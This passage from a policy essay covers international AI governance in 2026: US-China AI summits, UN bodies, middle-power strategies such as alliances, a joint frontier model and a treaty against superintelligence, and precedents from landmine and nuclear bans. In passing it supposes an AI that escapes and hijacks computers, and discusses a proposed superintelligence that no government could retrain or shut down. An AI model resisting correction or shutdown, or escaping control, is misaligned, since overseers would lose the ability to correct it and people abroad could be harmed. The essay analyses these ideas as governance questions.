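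Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. After three days, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reports no major breakthrough. The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI threatens humanity.

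When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They disagreed publicly about anything broader, as shown by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think those limits could strain the truce.

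The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that both leaders want humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller wording, in which AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Other countries would benefit if this made an accidental war less likely. But a drone picking its own target in a small conflict may not count as a major military action, and the countries where such drones fly had no say in the wording.

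The reported terms don't mention access for other countries or require anyone to warn them. If an American model escaped and began to hijack computers in Kenya, the United States could use the new channel to alert China without telling Kenya. Opening the channel to other governments would be a small concession, at least for incidents that have already crossed a border.

### A seat for every state at the United Nations

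In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not delegates, and no more than two may come from the same country. It summarises research each year but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Every state has a seat in the Dialogue. The founding resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and provides for a summary by the chairs instead of binding decisions. Neither body covers military AI.

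For the 118 countries that took part in none of the main earlier initiatives, a seat is an improvement. They can describe the harm they suffer, find allies and hear the same evidence as everyone else. A respected panel could also give them an independent estimate of the danger. But the panel cannot demand a company's test results, and the Dialogue cannot stop a training run. By the definitions above, these countries have gained consultation but not a vote. Access also has weak support at the UN, whose work on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills has focused mainly on voluntary funding.

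*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, proposes putting the UN at the centre of a much stronger system. It argues that AI's risks cross borders and that no country can escape them or contain them alone. It also criticises export controls, which restrict Chinese companies more than most, so the proposal serves Chinese interests too. Meanwhile, China has been settling its most sensitive AI questions with the United States alone. A poor country can accept the argument for the UN and still ask China whether it would obey a UN decision to stop a Chinese training run.

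### Whether exposure to a risk earns a say

Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. This principle would give nearly every country a claim to a say in decisions about frontier AI, because a runaway system could harm anyone. The claim is strongest where others impose the risk, as they do on a family living under a flight path. That family can at least vote for the government that regulates the airline, but a Kenyan family cannot vote for the governments that regulate frontier AI.

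Taken literally, the principle would give foreigners a vote on American interest rates and elections, which affect people everywhere, and few would accept that. AI differs in degree, because the possible harm includes death on a huge scale and the people exposed cannot protect themselves on their own. The case for giving them a say is stronger for decisions that create the danger, such as raising a training limit, than for the daily running of an inspectorate.

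It is also unclear who should hold the vote. One vote per state gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much weight as India. A government may ignore its own poorest citizens, or vote for whichever holder sells it cheap models. A worldwide vote also might not favour caution, because many governments fear exclusion more than catastrophe and could vote to loosen limits that people in California consider vital. That result would undermine the case for wide voting as a way to get a stricter treaty, but not the case from fairness, since people who would suffer from slower progress also have interests at stake.

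The most practical objection is that wide membership slows action. Suppose each member of a council has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible proposal, independently of the others. Under consensus, a council of two passes it 81 per cent of the time, a council of five 59 per cent, and a council of twenty 12 per cent. If three-quarters of the votes are enough, the council of twenty passes it about 99 per cent of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, and blocs can form, so the 99 per cent figure is too high. Even so, much of the delay comes from giving every member a veto, and countries can have a vote without having a veto.

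The United States and China would not let twenty other countries outvote them on their own laboratories. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem in 1990. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree to tighten its limits on a listed gas, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Neither group can overrule the other, no single country can block the decision, and the result binds every member, including those that voted against it. Members have so far always reached consensus without a vote, perhaps more easily because they know a vote is possible. An AI council could require the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members, which would give the two countries a veto each and the others a joint one.

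## Ally with a leader, build together, or start a treaty without them

The United States and China would have to consent to an AI council in which other countries had real votes, and neither has offered one. Other governments can wait for such an offer or act first. They could ally with one of the two in exchange for access and promises, pool their money and build their own frontier model, or start a treaty against superintelligence among themselves and press the United States and China to join.

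| Strategy | Burden it would reduce | What must be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Loss of access, and coercion by the ally | The ally wins the race safely and keeps its word | The ally breaks its promises or loses control of its AI |
| Joint development | Dependence on American and Chinese companies | Members pay for years and can buy enough chips | The project falls behind, or makes a catastrophe likelier |
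| Treaty first | The risk of a disaster, at its source | Members withstand retaliation, and the leaders value trade more than superintelligence | Members leave one by one, or the leaders race anyway |

### Help against China in exchange for access

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has a plan for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought assumes the United States needs their help, because nobody knows whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first or grow faster afterwards. These countries would keep supplying chips, host data centres and support American foreign policy. In return, they would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

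These countries' bargaining power depends on what they could do if Washington refused. Forethought proposes that they threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead, though it concedes that governments would not consider this today. The threat is especially hard to believe from Taiwan, which China claims.

Access to AI models alone might keep the allies prosperous. Making money from a model also takes factories, workers, suppliers and customers, most of which are outside the United States. Companies with similar models would also compete on price, unless one got far enough ahead to charge what it liked, in which case access alone would not be enough.

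A country with superintelligence might also stop needing allies, so it might not keep the promises it makes to them today. Forethought suggests two ways to hold the United States to its promises. Allies could demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. They could also demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would work only if no American president could retrain the system, switch it off or send soldiers to destroy it. Forethought admits that Americans might think it insane to give an AI so much power. Allies would also struggle to verify the arrangement, because they would have to judge whether the AI would win a fight against its human opponents, which they could not learn by inspecting a training run.

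Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a more ordinary alliance, in which the United Arab Emirates gave up on technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an OpenAI-led data-centre venture. It used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced models and heavy investment. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a country writes down what each side owes and when either may suspend the deal, and keeps enough engineers at home to manage without the deal. Such a country may still have to adopt its partner's standards and do without technology from its partner's rival.

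The Emirates' investments did not exempt them from the American cut-off of June 2026. Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who wants middle powers to use their chokepoints, considers agreements with Washington too volatile. He wants these countries to sign data-centre contracts with the AI companies, which would give the companies a reason to lobby for their foreign partners. But Anthropic had to comply when the American government ordered the June cut-off.

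### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls allying with a leading AI power the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the patron later ignores its sovereignty.

Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of getting there first. If it does, it has an 85 per cent chance of keeping control, then a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a great war, and finally an 80 per cent chance of honouring its promises. The ally's chance of winning the bet is

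0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43 per cent.

A perfectly binding American promise would raise it to 54 per cent. Forethought's plan mainly improves the last factor and perhaps the first. Better negotiation by the ally would not change the 15 per cent chance that an American superintelligence escapes control.

These invented figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because an ally might also do fairly well if China won, or if progress stalled before anyone gained a decisive advantage. An alliance could even reduce the danger if a longer American lead gave companies room to slow down. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins everything makes such a slowdown unlikely for now. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. If so, an ally that helps one side go faster adds to the risks it will bear.

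### A frontier model with many owners

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. It compares this with three alternatives. A country that buys access to closed models can be cut off. Downloadable models trail the frontier, and governments may stop their publication once they become dangerous enough. A national AI company is expensive and usually falls behind.

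Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, so twenty countries can pool their money to train a model that none of them could afford alone. Running the model costs more as more people use it, but each country can pay for its own users.

The blueprint is optimistic about how many top researchers the project could recruit. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left home decades ago and now have careers, families and shares in California, as well as people from countries that might never join. Probably far fewer would move, although good salaries and a project they believed in would attract some.

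The blueprint extends past trends to estimate that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the largest cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The EU already plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Leicht's estimate is far higher, at roughly $500 billion over four years and 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips, six times the combined minimum for the five European sites. Much of the gap is because the blueprint gives prices for one training run and one cluster, whereas a frontier company runs many experiments, replaces its models every few months and pays its staff throughout. Given how much American technology companies now spend, Leicht's figure looks closer to the real price of keeping up. The blueprint suggests that better methods could reduce spending,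 as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about $35 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.35 per cent of their income. NATO members have promised to raise core defence spending to ten times that share. But Leicht doubts that any treasury would now pay for a speculative project with no business plan, and he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the price. The project would also depend on American chips and coding agents, which the US government could withhold.

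The blueprint cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as encouraging precedents for countries building complicated things together. It also mentions ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, which shows how slow such projects can be. ITER was due to start up in 2016 and is now scheduled to begin research in 2034. To avoid such delays, the blueprint proposes that member states oversee the managers without approving each of their decisions, and Leicht wants an organization as close as possible to a private company.

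Several other analysts advise against trying. Forethought thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up, and Chatham House does not expect the EU to become a frontier leader. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States and China in every part of AI and should not aim for self-sufficiency. If they fell short and built a joint model a year behind the frontier, it would be worse than models anyone can now download for free. Its main value would be as insurance, since no foreign government could withdraw it, and it would become more valuable if China and the United States stopped companies from publishing model weights.

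### What another developer adds to the danger

According to Forethought, one drawback of a world with many strong powers is more racing to develop dangerous technology. A joint project would add another competitor to that race. Suppose two existing developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 9.75 per cent. A third developer with the same risk would raise it to 14.3 per cent. Even a much more careful third developer, with a 2 per cent risk, would raise it to 11.6 per cent.

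The project could make up for this by making its rivals safer. In the example, it would have to lower each rival's risk from 5 per cent to about 4. Abecassis and colleagues think a responsible project could lead companies to compete for researchers who care about safety. It could also publish its safety methods, or give its members enough influence to negotiate limits. But American and Chinese companies might respond to a new competitor by hurrying.

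Building a frontier model would also make the members holders, who would owe Kenya or Peru the same tests, warnings and compensation that they now want from the United States. Kenya would gain another supplier but would still have no say in how carefully any of them worked.

### A treaty that starts with the outsiders

The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager prefer a third strategy, a treaty against superintelligence that middle powers could start while the United States and China are still racing. Members could use inspection rules like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The new part of the proposal is the pressure on countries that stay out.

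Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would jointly impose tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set out in advance which research triggers which penalty. It would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and let members claim a right of self-defence.

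The treaty would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people, so governments could sign early without paying for sanctions that were too weak to work. Growing membership is then meant to change the leaders' incentives, since either leader could badly damage the other by joining first.

MIRI's governance team has argued that a ban can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Middle powers control many of the factories, but American companies design the leading chips and run most of the cloud. The coalition would also have to know what outsiders were doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a central problem is whether anyone could verify limits on superintelligence and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Members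 could inspect one another, but they would have to rely on satellite pictures, electricity use and whistleblowers to judge a secret American or Chinese project.

The first step would also hurt the members. Almost all frontier AI services come from the United States and China, so strict limits on imports could leave users in member countries, such as clinics, with little except models they had already downloaded.

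### Who would make up the 20 per cent

The table uses approximate figures, with world output at about $117 trillion and world population at about 8.3 billion.

| Possible members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Australia | 1.6% | 0.3% |
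| These six together | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| The six and India | 33.7% | 26.8% |
| The six, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34.0% | 21.1% |

The six rich members easily pass the output test but have fewer than half the people they need, a shortfall of about 900 million. Large developing countries would therefore decide whether the treaty took effect. India alone could close the gap, but it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November it signed the American declaration on AI supply chains. Without India, the six would need several very large countries to join, and losing any of the four in the last row would drop the coalition below 20 per cent.

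Those countries tend to fear exclusion from AI more than AI itself, so Europe and Japan would have to offer them something. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union and the United States objected. If the EU and a large group of other countries cannot agree on who should host a discussion, they will find it much harder to agree on shared sanctions.

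The threshold is also a poor measure of leverage over AI. India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Australia, Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia could together pass both tests without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, and so would lack those countries' chokepoints. Also requiring that the members control certain steps in the supply chain would fix this but make the treaty harder to start.

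If the coalition did form, it could be powerful, because India, China and the six rich members would together have about half of world output and the United States would face them alone. China is behind in the AI race and might gain from stopping it, but it would have to stop too and trust inspectors to catch any American cheating.

### Retaliation and defection

The United States could respond to the coalition's members one at a time. It might threaten Canada first, because Canada's goods exports to the United States are worth nearly a fifth of its national income, compared with about 3 per cent for the EU. It could also offer Canada an exemption for leaving. In Barrett's terms, the treaty would last only if Canada still preferred to stay.

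Members could share the losses. If an American embargo cost Canada 15 per cent of its income, or about $340 billion a year, compensation would take about 1 per cent of the six rich members' combined income, which is large but possible. But the others would have losses of their own, and money could not replace everything. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. A heavy penalty for leaving would make members less likely to give in, but also make governments more reluctant to join.

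The United States could apply this pressure most easily before the threshold took effect, when each signatory had committed little to the treaty. Timing would also affect how well the signatories' sanctions worked. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away might accept a deep recession to get it first. Sanctions would work better on a government that expected to wait ten years or doubted that it could control the result.

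### Whether members could use force

Countries are mostly free to stop trading with one another, subject to the trade agreements they have signed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not consider the American embargo on Nicaragua a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The UN Charter, however, forbids military force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence, which the Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China could each veto any authorisation.

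Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the test in an American letter of 1841 about the Caroline, a steamer that British forces had destroyed. Under that test, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming". A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system next year does not meet it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a nuclear weapon later, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

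Supporters of the treaty could reply that the Charter's drafters never considered research that might kill everyone, and that after such an "attack" nobody would be left to defend. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but middle powers could not change it for the United States by signing a treaty among themselves, because a treaty binds only its parties and the Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

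An attack on a data centre in Texas would also risk retaliation by a nuclear power. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but they could hardly threaten to use them over a training run whose danger nobody could measure. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself lists a war started by a pre-emptive attack as one of the three likely outcomes of a race. A treaty that claimed a right to make such attacks could cause the war it was meant to prevent. The treaty's supply limits and inspections would still make sense without that clause.

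### The landmine ban

Countries that do not build frontier AI cannot test this strategy on AI in advance, but middle powers have started treaties against weapons. In 1996 a conference that worked by consensus tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only willing states took part, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it and stayed out. Russia, China and India also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

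The ban changed what some non-members did. The open trade in these mines nearly stopped. The United States, which had already halted its exports in 1992, later stopped making the mines too, and has used only one since the Gulf War of 1991. It also became a leading donor to mine clearance. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 10 a day in 2012. The treaty and the end of several wars probably both contributed to the decline.

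Russia, however, is not a member of the mine ban treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Casualties have risen again, to about 17 a day. Five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have left the treaty, and about 160 remain. ThePrint, an Indian news site, links these withdrawals to Russian threats.

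Armies also gave up landmines fairly easily because they had other ways to defend a border, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power has no substitute for it. The ban's supporters could point to thousands of people who had lost limbs, whereas the worst AI disasters are still forecasts.

### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel, because its supporters wanted to restrain the most powerful states. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for it, the Netherlands voted against, and every nuclear-armed state stayed away. It forbids members to have nuclear weapons, host them or help anyone else get them. It took effect in January 2021 and by late 2025 had 74 members, none of which has nuclear weapons or a formal promise of American nuclear protection.

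The nuclear-armed states have not given up any warheads because of the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. Nuclear arsenals have since become more modern, and China's has also become much larger.

The nuclear-armed states nevertheless took the treaty seriously enough to oppose it. After Sweden voted for it in 2017, the American defence secretary reportedly warned that signing would harm military cooperation, and in 2019 Sweden decided not to sign. In 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, but none did. It had more success with Sweden, a rich country that wanted American protection, and a coalition against superintelligence would need many such countries.

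The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has influenced some investors. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, partly because of the treaty. The treaty's members are also working out how to help people harmed by nuclear tests, whom nuclear-armed states have helped grudgingly. A similar AI treaty might make investors more cautious and lead its members to organise help for victims without slowing any AI laboratory.

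### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, a meeting lost more than a day because Russia blocked its rules of procedure. Members then agreed only to consider the elements of a possible agreement, not to negotiate one.

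Supporters of new rules win every vote at the United Nations in New York, where a majority is enough. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from United Nations records, and the 2025 count comes from Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
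| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The latest resolution had 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The opponents are few but important. Russia voted against all three resolutions in the table. India opposed the first, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained on it. The United States supported the first and opposed the third. These countries include several of the leading makers of military drones.

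Lopsided votes have produced little on nuclear weapons either. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 120 to 0, with 60 abstentions, for international arrangements to protect states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. A proposal for a nuclear-free zone in the Middle East won 171 votes to 3 in committee that year, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). There is still no general treaty providing that protection, and no such zone in the Middle East.

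In September 2026 the experts in Geneva finally adopted a text on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text before its adoption. They removed references to design and development, and to whether people can predict, explain and trace what a weapon does. They also limited the text to the laws of war, leaving out the rest of international law. Without the references to design, the rules would mainly cover how armies use the weapons and would do little to cover what companies may build. Human Rights Watch still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

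The decision fell to a review conference that November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for such weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement contains no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement, but campaigners called it a delay.

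So far the talks have done little to change what military powers do. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that armies already use autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, though not yet widely. The years of discussion in Geneva may have contributed to Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, but the two leaders accepted no inspections.

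The seven countries could now do what Canada did in 1996 and negotiate elsewhere with whoever is willing. They could then restore the rules on design and development, and Russia could not stop them. Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The treaty might still reduce exports and make some companies and armies more cautious, as the landmine ban did. It would be less likely to restrain a country at war that believed autonomous weapons were helping it win.
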